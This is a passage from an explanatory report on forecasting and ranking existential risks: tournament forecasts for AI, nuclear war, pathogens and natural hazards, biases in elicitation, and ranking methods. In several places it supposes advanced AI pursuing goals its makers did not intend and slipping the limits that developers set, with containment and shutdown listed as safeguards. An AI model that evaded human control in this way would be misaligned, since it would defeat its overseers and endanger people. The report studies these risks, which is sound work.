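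It is hard to pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that won't be resolved until 2100, and impossible to pay them for correctly predicting human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and there are few early signs of long-run outcomes. For questions beyond 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predicted what other superforecasters and experts would answer, and those who came closest scored highest. They also paid cash prizes for the explanations that teammates found most useful.

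Reciprocal scoring has some experimental support. On questions with checkable answers, forecasters scored this way did as well as forecasters scored on the real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group. But the rule rewards agreement with the crowd, so even if the whole crowd is wrong about the year 2100, the forecaster who comes closest to its answer gets the best score.

### The forecasts

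These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The last column is an illustration, which divides the extinction figure by the catastrophe figure.

| Cause | Global catastrophe (over 10% dead within five years) | Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | Share of catastrophes that end in extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
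| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Non-anthropogenic, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |

The two pathogen rows are not fully comparable. The organizers left the questions about engineered pathogens out of the tournament because the institute's funders worried that debate might spread dangerous ideas. They asked these questions once in a survey afterwards, so the answers did not go through the tournament's four stages.

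The second table compares the superforecasters with experts on the risk in question. For "any cause", it compares them with the experts from all fields combined. The ratios are illustrative.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
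| Non-anthropogenic extinction | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 1 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 2 |

The expert panels were small, with about 30 people for AI and about 10 for nuclear weapons. Experts and forecasters gave almost the same answer on asteroids and similar hazards, which have a historical record. The experts were therefore not more alarmed about everything, a possibility Karger had considered beforehand. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's review of the results, also found that the two groups generally agreed where past data were clear and disagreed about events that had never happened.

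The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that, within each group, people who gave higher figures for AI also tended to give higher figures for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how fragile the world is in general. That affects the size of the estimates more than the ratios between them, and both groups put the probability of extinction from AI at about five times that of extinction from nuclear weapons (illustration).

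### Checking the forecasts against each other

We can check with a few simple calculations whether the forecasts make sense together. The figure for natural risk passes, because it is roughly 0.006% a century (an illustrative calculation), about half the tightest upper bound inferred from survival in the fossil record.

The nuclear figure is harder to reconcile with the evidence. A 0.074% chance is about 1 in 1,350, while the evidence on soot and famine pointed to well below 1 in 10,000 a century. The forecasts also imply that 0.2% of nuclear catastrophes by 2030 would end in extinction, 0.5% of those by 2050, and 1.9% of those by 2100 (illustration). A forecaster could defend that rise by expecting far larger arsenals late in the century. It could also be a sign that people struggle to think about probabilities much smaller than 0.1%. The nuclear experts' 0.55% is even harder to defend,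 because it is more than five times Toby Ord's figure for existential risk from nuclear war, which covers permanent collapse as well as extinction.

The rows for named causes add up to an extinction risk of 0.47%, but the superforecasters put extinction from any cause at 1% (illustration). Medians need not add up exactly, and some forecasters may have left room for unknown dangers. Even so, the unexplained 0.53 percentage points are more than the entry for AI.

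Answers to questions about the distant future were more inconsistent. Williams reports that superforecasters expected humanity to last until about the year 15,000, with 500 billion more people born, while experts expected extinction around 6261, after 135 billion more births. At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, three to four times as many people would be born by those dates as each group predicted. College graduates in a separate survey expected extinction around 2500 and only 9 billion more births. As an illustration, 9 billion births would take about 70 years at the present rate.

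### Who took part, and who changed their minds

The organizers hoped that argument would bring the groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed version, that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they had little reason to fear that events would soon prove them wrong.

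Extinction from AI was a partial exception. The AI experts' median fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' from 0.5% to 0.38%. Karger puts little weight on these declines because news during the tournament might have caused them. Dropouts also make changes over time harder to interpret. Commenters on the institute's announcement, citing the full report, put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters.

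They also note that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider existential risk a top priority. Its strong presence probably raised the experts' figures for AI by an unknown amount. Selection could also have lowered the experts' figures, because Karger thinks some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part. Three superforecasters declined his invitation because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, so those who took part may be more worried than superforecasters in general.

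The debate lacked depth in places. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the discussion was spread too thinly over 59 questions. In the comments on the announcement, other participants describe slow written exchanges among a dozen people, most of them anonymous. Karger recalls experts who based their forecasts on Ord's book and superforecasters who replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion. If experts relied on Ord, their agreement with him does not independently support his numbers.

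However, more time and better discussion might not have helped much. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. At the start, the worried group put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. After each spending 50 to 100 hours on the project, they understood one another's arguments, but their estimates had hardly converged. They also looked for events before 2030 that would settle the disagreement, but the best one they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point in expectation.

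Much of the disagreement between the worried and sceptical groups was about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. When Karger's team asked about the next thousand years and widened the outcome to include the loss of half the population together with a large drop in wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Their estimates are much further apart when the comparison ends in 2100.

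### Percentages and odds

In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimates of the probability were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both fell between the estimates of the superforecasters and the experts.

The researchers then showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) through death by lightning (1 in 300,000) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). They asked the same people to estimate the risks again by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5% (illustration), and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

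Neither answer is very reliable. People who mean "very unlikely" may write 2% when thinking in percentages, because most of the percentages they see in daily life lie between 1 and 99. The second format pushes estimates down, and the new medians are only slightly beyond the rarest example on the list. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest examples, and several people chose the lowest number still available. Because the researchers changed the format and added examples at the same time, the experiment can't show which had more effect.

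Examples can still help. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American will die of a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than 1 in a million. When he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one anecdote about a risk with good statistics, but researchers can repeat the exercise with hundreds of people and many rare events to see which way of asking gives the most accurate answers.

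As of 2024, the institute had not tested whether the format changes the answers of superforecasters and experts. In comments on the announcement, one of its employees expected a smaller effect, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most of the experts had already thought about their views. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would matter. For illustration, if the change of format lowered the superforecasters' figure for AI by a factor of 1,000 instead of 750,000, the figure would drop from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000. Until someone runs the test, the tournament's smallest percentages are uncertain by an unknown factor.

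### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared these answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability that each group had assigned to what happened on three tests of language models (mathematics problems, exam questions and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

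| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the MATH test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on the MMLU test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on the QuALITY test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better here, but all four results came from a general surge in the ability of language models, so they are weaker evidence in the experts' favour than four independent results would be. In climate technology, the experts' optimism about progress made their forecasts less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

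The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that both groups easily beat the educated public, but that the typical individual forecaster did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, or one that current trends would continue. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not beyond the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on such questions but would be useless for a danger with no precedent.

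Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risk, so we cannot yet use their track record to judge whether 0.38% or 3% is nearer the truth for AI. Reciprocal scores, which measure how well participants predicted other people's answers, seem to support the lower figure. Among the fifth of participants with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. But that group included only five AI experts, and Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher because they predicted one another well, which may reflect a small community whose members talk a lot.

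AI has advanced faster than the superforecasters expected, but their own conditional forecasts suggest that correcting for this would not raise their figure to the experts' level. Among the superforecasters who also answered a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. In the survey, they gave a median of 1% on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. The corresponding medians for the experts were 2% and 6%. The experts' median is therefore still six times the superforecasters' when both groups assume AGI by 2070, because they disagree about what happens after AGI arrives. As further evidence of this disagreement, AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

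### Newer surveys

The tournament closed shortly before the release of ChatGPT. The institute asked a few of the forecasters again in May 2023, and most kept their answers, but the 2022 figures may not be what the same people would say today.

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. One question in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) is when AI will succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gives a 50% chance that this happens by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts in 2046, so superforecasters no longer consistently expect slower AI progress than experts do. An assessor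 can use the new forecasts to update Carlsmith's first premise, but they concern only the speed of progress and offer no direct evidence about whether people will keep control.

Surveys of AI researchers reach many more specialists, but their answers also depend on how the questions are worded. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. They gave the same chance that every occupation would be fully automated by 2116, although the two questions sound much alike. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The lower end of that range is well short of half, and the outcomes include disasters that leave people alive, so it would be wrong to report that half of researchers expect a 10% chance of extinction. The journal version is from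 2026, but the answers date from 2023.

The choice of respondents can affect the estimate as much as the wording of the question. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The tournament's experts had put extinction at 6%. The broader outcome and four years of AI progress explain some of the difference, but selection may also contribute, since people who think the risk is small seldom make a career of reducing it.

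### Rules for asking and for reading

Anyone who runs an elicitation for a comparison of risks can avoid the worst of these problems at modest cost:

- Fix the definitions before recruiting anyone, and put every hazard through the same procedure. If one topic is too sensitive for open debate, collect private forecasts on all of them so that at least one set is comparable.
- Keep a record of who refuses, who drops out and what they forecast before leaving.
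- Have forecasters practise on rare events with known frequencies. Then ask one random half for percentages and the other for odds. If the halves differ by a factor of 100, publish both.
- Ask for the chance of a catastrophe, the chance of extinction given that catastrophe, and the chance of extinction directly. When the first two multiplied together don't match the third, return the answers to the forecaster.
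- Ask for the total as well as the parts, and ask what would explain any remainder.
- Include a few questions that will resolve within two or three years and that people on different sides answer differently. The tournament had plenty of short-term questions, but people who disagreed about extinction gave surprisingly similar answers to them.

Readers of published figures should first check how the individual answers were combined. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 20%. The median is 0.1% and the mean is about 2.1%. The median protects better against a careless answer, but it would still be 0.1% if the tenth forecaster said 90%. A reader who thinks the dissenter might be right needs the mean or, better, the full list of answers.

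People misread confidence intervals in a similar way. For the tournament's median forecasts of total extinction risk, the upper end of the interval was only about two to five times the lower end, depending on the group. These intervals show how well the organizers know each group's median, not how well anyone knows the risk. The gap between superforecasters and experts is wider than any of the intervals.

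The true risk may also lie outside the range between the two groups' estimates. Both could be too high if people inflate small probabilities, or too low if both groups have missed something about AI. Karger advises running a decision with each group's figure to see whether the answer changes. Suppose a safeguard would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from AI. It would cut the risk by 0.3 percentage points on the experts' figure and by 0.038 on the superforecasters'. If the safeguard is worth its cost at 0.038, the decision to buy it doesn't depend on which group is right. If it is worth its cost only at 0.3, the decision depends on a dispute that four months of debate did not resolve, and the assessor should say so next to the number.

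## Turning the estimates into a ranking

Assessors commonly rank hazards in one of three ways. Ranking by probability shows which catastrophe is most likely. Ranking by several attributes at once, such as deaths and damage to institutions, shows which hazard is worst in the respects people care about. Ranking by what extra work on each hazard would achieve shows where to spend the next dollar. The same hazard can come first on one list and last on another, so the assessor needs to know what the ranking is for before choosing a method.

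### By probability

The best-known ranking is in Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord gave his personal estimate of the existential risk from each source over the next hundred years and put the total at about 1 in 6. The last column is illustrative.

| Source | Ord's estimate | If he is wrong by up to a factor of three |
|---|---|---|
| AI with goals its makers did not intend | 1 in 10 | 3% to 30% |
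| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 1% to 10% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| All natural risk except pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.003% to 0.03% |

Ord meant the numbers to be right only to the order of magnitude, and the last column shows how that affects the ranking. The ranges for AI and engineered pandemics overlap, so either could rank first. Both stay above nuclear war, which stays just above natural risk.

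*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* also warns that people could anchor too strongly on Ord's figures. That may already have happened in the 2022 tournament, where some experts relied on his book.

Ord, in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, reviewed four of the risks but gave no new numbers. He had rounded most of the originals to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had moved that far. He did say which way they had moved:

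- Climate change was down. Emissions were heading well below the worst pathway, and climate scientists had narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.
- Nuclear war was up. Russia had invaded Ukraine, arsenals looked likely to grow, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear risk, had withdrawn.
- Pandemics were mixed. Several Covid vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten years, but governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic.
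- AI was mixed. Language models had absorbed a great deal about human values and were not inherently agents, and governments had begun to take the risk seriously. But the largest technology companies were now racing each other.

The point about agents has weakened since then, because developers now rely on AI agents for much of their engineering.

Ord also separates changes in a risk from changes in our estimate of it. Lower emissions made climate change less dangerous, while the narrower estimated range for warming showed that it had been less dangerous all along. The fall in asteroid 2024 YR4's impact probability was also a change in the estimate. A ranking that tracks trends should distinguish the two, because only changes in the risk itself show whether people's efforts are working.

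### By several attributes

In 2022 the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, and the Department of Homeland Security asked RAND to carry it out. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers six hazards and four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of human capability, which includes health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed few people but brought civil society to a halt could count as a catastrophe under this scheme.

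They gave likelihoods where they could but did not centre the assessment on them, for two reasons. Evidence is sparse for many of the hazards, and they doubted that asking experts for probabilities would help much with very new or poorly understood ones. The hazards also arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Instead, they asked the same questions about every hazard: how it could unfold, what harm it would do, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is.

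| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Risk over the next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data, little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Increasing |
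| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | One super-eruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on when, where and global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | A 3 km object about every 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or decreasing |

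The table lists AI risk as "increasing", but Willis and colleagues write elsewhere in the assessment that the uncertainty is too large to determine the change in AI risk with any confidence. Copying the table without that caveat makes the trend look better established than it is.

Sources differ even on the best-measured row, so "good evidence" does not mean that they agree on the number. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall list one impact by an asteroid at least 5 km across every 6 million years. Larger asteroids should hit less often than smaller ones, so that figure and RAND's cannot both be right. The gap is small next to the range for nuclear war.

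RAND's approach helps a government decide how to manage each hazard, but not which to deal with first. Willis and colleagues chart the hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is, and use the chart to suggest types of response. Small asteroids would do regional damage and are well understood, so governments can prepare for them with ordinary emergency plans. AI with unintended goals could do worldwide damage and is poorly understood, so the researchers recommend further research and strategies that would hold up in many possible futures.

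An assessor can rank some of the hazards in such a table without weighting the attributes. If one hazard is at least as bad as another on every attribute and worse on at least one, it ranks higher however the attributes are weighted. On RAND's figures, global nuclear war ranks above a 300-metre asteroid impact by this rule. Such an impact would devastate one country and happens about once in 100,000 years, while global nuclear war could kill billions and its risk is rising.

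Most pairs are not so simple. Suppose, for illustration, that hazard A scores 9 for deaths and 2 for damage to institutions, while hazard B scores 5 and 8. With weight w on deaths and 1 − w on institutions, A ranks higher only if

9w + 2(1 − w) > 5w + 8(1 − w)

which holds when w is above 0.6. Publishing that threshold is better than choosing a weight, because readers can then see whether their own values put A or B first.

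### Asking people to deliberate

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) designed a procedure for finding out how people weigh such attributes. Organizers of earlier ranking exercises had described risks inconsistently and had not checked whether the rankings were valid or reproducible.

The organizers first write a summary sheet for each hazard, with the same attributes in the same layout. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the hazards alone. Each participant then ranks the attributes by importance, and the organizers use those priorities to calculate a second ranking of the hazards. If the two rankings differ, the participant has to work out why. A group then discusses the hazards and agrees on a ranking. Finally, each person gives their own ranking, which may differ from the group's.

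*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method on 218 risk managers, who ranked the health and safety risks to pupils at a fictitious school. The managers' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from their priorities. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* compared deliberative rankings with answers to a national survey and found the rankings better informed, with less evidence of bias.

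School accidents have statistics behind them, but hazards without a record are harder to rank, as a trial in 2012 showed. Three groups of Americans, 26 people in all, ranked ten threats to the United States. They broadly agreed on natural disasters, but the groups placed a terrorist nuclear explosion first, third and sixth. Participants knew that such an explosion would be terrible but disagreed about whether it was likely. Some argued that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, and others that weapons always spread in the end. AI would cause the same difficulty. Deliberation can reveal what people value, but it cannot supply a probability that the writers of the summary sheet did not have.

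Discussion also makes people agree more, but agreement doesn't always mean they have learned something. In the 2012 trial, the average correlation between participants' rankings rose in every group, from 0.15–0.44 at the start to 0.54–0.77 at the end. Participants said they had learned from the sheets and the discussion. But their final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first rankings, so some may have just deferred to the group. Organizers should publish the first and last rankings side by side.

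A plain ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are, a drawback that *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes from an exercise at the Department of Homeland Security. For example, on Ord's figures, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, and engineered pandemics are 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but a numbered list shows both gaps as one place.

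### By what extra work would achieve

The benefit of extra work on a risk is the size of the risk multiplied by the share of it that the work would remove, so a large risk is not always the best one to work on. The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| Hazard | Existential risk | Share that an extra $100 million removes | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1 million |
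| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1 in 500 | 2 in 1 million |
| Asteroids | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |

In this table, AI is 50 times as dangerous as nuclear war, but money spent on nuclear war does twice as much good. Nuclear war ranks above AI if work on it removes more than 50 times as large a share of its risk as work on AI does. An assessor who can't fill in the third column can still calculate this break-even ratio and ask people in both fields whether it is plausible.

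A benefit-cost study puts a money value on the harm avoided and compares it with the cost of the work. Willis and colleagues cite Jason Matheny, who argued in 2007 that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even at a very low probability, since the benefit includes all future human lives. That argument can justify spending on any extinction risk, but it does not help to choose between them. The value of the future is the same for each risk, so the ranking depends only on the size of the risk, the share of it the work would remove, and the cost.

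The share of a risk that spending would remove is usually the least reliable estimate, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen. Scaling the estimate up can help expose a careless guess. If, for illustration, every $100 million removed 1/500 of the current risk of nuclear war, $50 billion would eliminate it. Nobody believes that, so the 1/500 figure can hold only for the cheapest and most promising projects, and the study should include an estimate of how quickly the returns fall.

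Astronomers have already found most of the large asteroids, so another telescope would find far fewer than the first ones did. The loss of MacArthur's money probably means that good projects on nuclear risk lack funding. Willis and colleagues know of no credible way to prevent a super-eruption, but food stockpiles would help after an eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war. Counting their benefit for only one of those hazards would undervalue them. Willis and colleagues also find technical and logistical options for every hazard except catastrophic risk from AI, where the available measures are regulation and research. The returns on AI work are therefore hard to estimate, though not necessarily low.

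Some work increases risk. Scientists have made pathogens more dangerous to study them, and such research is among the sources of extreme pandemics that worried Ord most. He prefers measures such as air filtration and routine genetic testing of waste water, which work against both natural and engineered diseases and do not help an attacker. A benefit-cost study should therefore allow the share of risk a project removes to be negative. If every project in the study appears to reduce risk, the researchers probably have not looked for harm.

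### Changing the outcome

Anyone who ranks risks by probability should try a few ways of overturning the ranking. The easiest is to change the outcome being forecast, which reverses the superforecasters' order. They rated nuclear weapons as more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100 (4% versus 2.13%), but AI as more likely to cause extinction (0.38% versus 0.074%).

Expected deaths combine catastrophe and extinction in one measure, but the ranking still depends on further assumptions. For example, if the population is 8 billion and a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of it, the superforecasters' figures imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI and 37 million from nuclear war. Nuclear war ranks first if a typical catastrophe short of extinction kills more than about 1.1 billion people. If future people count as well, extinction outweighs everything else and AI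 leads by a factor of about five. Two people may therefore agree on every forecast but rank AI and nuclear war differently, only because they disagree about how much the future counts.

The gap between AI and natural risk also depends on which outcome is compared. The superforecasters' figure for global catastrophe from AI is about 43 times their figure for asteroids and similar hazards, but only twice their figure for natural risk once natural pandemics are included. For extinction, their figure for AI is still about 60 times their figure for all natural causes together (illustration).

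### Changing the group

The tournament's experts and superforecasters both ranked AI above nuclear weapons, and nuclear weapons above asteroids and similar hazards, as causes of extinction. The rank of engineered pandemics depends on whose estimates are used. Ord puts their risk at 33 times that of nuclear war, while the superforecasters put it at about a seventh (illustration). These ratios differ by a factor of more than 200. Ord's figures cover all existential risk and the superforecasters' cover only extinction, but this can explain only part of the difference.

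The general public ranks the hazards differently. RAND's *U.S. Adults' Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* surveyed US adults about the same six hazards as RAND's assessment. Other polls, which list more dangers, show how much the ranking depends on the wording of the question. In a YouGov poll, 70% of Americans thought nuclear weapons were at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, 67% thought the same of a world war and 62% of an act of God. Those were the three highest figures, so AI ranked below an act of God, but it ranked just above one when YouGov asked how concerned people were.

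Rethink Priorities (2024) asked people in the UK to name, without prompting, the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next hundred years. An estimated 58% of British adults would name climate change, 42% nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, 37% pandemics, 10% natural disasters and 9% AI. These percentages measure how many people would name a danger among their three, not how likely they think it is, so the 9% excludes anyone who considers AI the fourth most likely cause.

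These polls are poor evidence about the size of the risks, since most respondents have never studied them, but they are better evidence about what the public will support. Willis and colleagues cite research showing that people want stricter regulation of hazards they dread, and that each additional death adds less to their response. A government that ranks AI first will probably have to explain its ranking to the public.

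### Pushing the estimates to their limits

The next step is to test the ranking by moving each estimate to the end of its range most likely to change the order. For natural risk, the loosest upper bound inferred from humanity's survival is about 1 in 12,000 a year, after allowing for survivorship bias. Applied to 2027 through 2100, that rate gives an illustrative total of about 0.6%, which is above the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI. Someone who wanted to rank asteroids, volcanoes and natural disease above AI could therefore do so by choosing these figures.

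That ranking relies on the 0.6% figure, which is right only if humanity has survived 200,000 years against odds of about a million to one. At a more reasonable 10% chance of survival, the ceiling by 2100 is 0.09%, or 0.15% with the allowance for survivorship bias (illustration). Among superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%, about the same as the 0.09% ceiling. But this compares a low estimate for AI with the highest natural risk reasonably consistent with humanity's survival record. The superforecasters' own estimate for all natural hazards, about 0.006%, is far lower than both figures.

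The extremes are further apart for nuclear war. The nuclear experts put the risk of extinction at 0.55%, higher than the superforecasters' figure for AI. Putting Luke Oman's guess about soot into Vasco Grilo's chain gives a risk as low as 1 in 2.4 million by 2100 (illustration), well below natural risk.

Comparing extremes shows whether an order could be wrong, but not how likely that is. If the assessor can describe the uncertainty in each estimate by a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that hazard A really exceeds hazard B is

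Φ( log R / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B) )

Here R is the ratio of the two central estimates, each σ is the spread of one estimate, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth and the errors are independent. If the central estimate for AI is five times the one for nuclear war, the probability that the two are ranked correctly is about 79%. If it is 88 times the one for asteroids and similar hazards, the probability is about 99%.

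A forecaster's general view of how fragile the world is affects every estimate, so independence between estimates is a poor assumption. In an illustrative calculation, a correlation of 0.5 raises the first result from 79% to 87%. A ranking can therefore be more reliable than the estimates it is based on.

AI still ranks above natural risk for extinction, unless humanity has been extraordinarily lucky. For global catastrophe, the estimated risk from AI is only twice the natural risk, a gap too small to rely on. AI probably ranks above nuclear war for extinction, but the superforecasters rank nuclear war higher for global catastrophe. Nuclear war ranks above natural risk for global catastrophe, but their order for extinction is uncertain. Engineered pandemics could rank almost anywhere.

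### Frequencies and credences in one table

A more basic objection to such comparisons is that listing a frequency and a credence as percentages in the same column makes them look like the same kind of thing. A reader may then trust the AI figure as much as the asteroid one, or dismiss both.

The usual reply is that governments compare these risks anyway when they set budgets. A government that has to choose between asteroid-detection telescopes and AI safety research implies a view about the relative risks whichever it funds. In practice, leaving AI out of the table often amounts to setting its risk at zero, which hardly anyone who has studied the question would defend.

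The reply is right about the choice but does not address the concern about presentation. Suppose one urn holds 1 red ball in 100, and a second holds an unknown proportion that you estimate at 1 in 100 on average. The chance of red on a single draw is the same for both, but only the second urn would be worth paying to look inside. Likewise, an uncertain credence is a reason to spend on research as well as on protection. Such a credence can also change quickly, unlike the rate of asteroid impacts. The AI experts' median for extinction halved during the tournament.

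The table should therefore include both measured frequencies and credences, each labelled as such so that readers can take the distinction into account when they use the ranking. A twofold difference can be meaningful between two measured frequencies but means very little between two credences, because informed groups differ by more than that about a single hazard.

### A format that shows the uncertainty

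A numbered list would leave out almost all the results of these tests, so the table below shows the ranks each hazard could take. It is an illustration for extinction by 2100. The central figures are the superforecasters' medians, except for natural risk, where the figure is the sum of their separate figures for pathogens and other hazards. The ranges come from the tests above, and the trends follow RAND's assessment.

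| Hazard | Possible ranks | Central figure | Range | Evidence | Trend in the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1 to 3 | 0.38% | 0.09% to 3% | Low: credence only | Up, by an unknown amount |
| Nuclear war | 1 to 4 | 0.07% | 1 in 2.4 million to 0.55% | Medium: good on blast, poor on soot and survival | Up |
| Engineered pathogens | 1 to 4 | 0.01% | No firm upper end | Low: credence only | Up, though defences are improving |
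| All natural risk | 2 to 4 | 0.006% | Up to 0.09% | High on frequency, low on lethality | Level, except for pandemics |

To find a hazard's best possible rank, the assessor sets it at the top of its range and the others at the bottom of theirs, then counts how many are still above it. Reversing the extremes gives its worst possible rank. The ranges for AI and natural risk only just meet, so natural risk cannot rank first. If the assessor used the 0.15% ceiling, the two ranges would overlap and AI's worst possible rank would become fourth.

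Engineered pathogens have no upper figure because Ord's 1 in 30 estimate includes outcomes other than extinction and covers years after 2100. Leaving the figure blank is better than using a number for a different outcome. Whoever commissioned the ranking can also see from the blank where another study would help most.

This table should be accompanied by a second one that ranks the risks of global catastrophe, where nuclear war would move up. It also needs a date, because the row for AI could be outdated within months, although the row for asteroids will change little in ten years unless astronomers find one on a collision course. Each row should also list the evidence that would change it most. For nuclear war, that is better measurements of soot from burning cities, and for AI, it is evidence on whether developers can keep capable agents within the limits set for them.

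## Deciding whether a risk can be avoided or only reduced

A hazard's rank shows how dangerous it is, but not what anyone can do about it. People can avoid a risk by removing its source, reduce it by making the disaster less likely, or limit the harm if the disaster happens. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and they have to accept it. In the chain used for existing weapons, p = c × g × e, avoiding a risk reduces c to zero, reducing it makes c smaller, and limiting the harm makes g or e smaller.

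| Hazard | Avoid | Reduce | Limit | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Deflect a known asteroid | Find more of them early | Evacuate, store food | Objects found too late |
| Supervolcanoes | No known way | No known way | Store food | Almost the whole chance of an eruption |
| Nuclear war | Dismantle all arsenals | Better warning systems, control of fissile material | Fewer warheads, food relief | Rearmament |
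| Engineered pathogens | Never make the worst ones | Control of laboratories and materials | Air filtration, vaccines | Secret programmes, accidents |
| Self-improving AI | A ban that holds | Safety research, slower development | Containment, shutdown | Disputed |

Deflecting an asteroid avoids one particular impact. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and changed its orbit, so the method can work on small objects. Surveys and deflection only reduce the overall risk from asteroids, because astronomers may spot one too late to deflect it.

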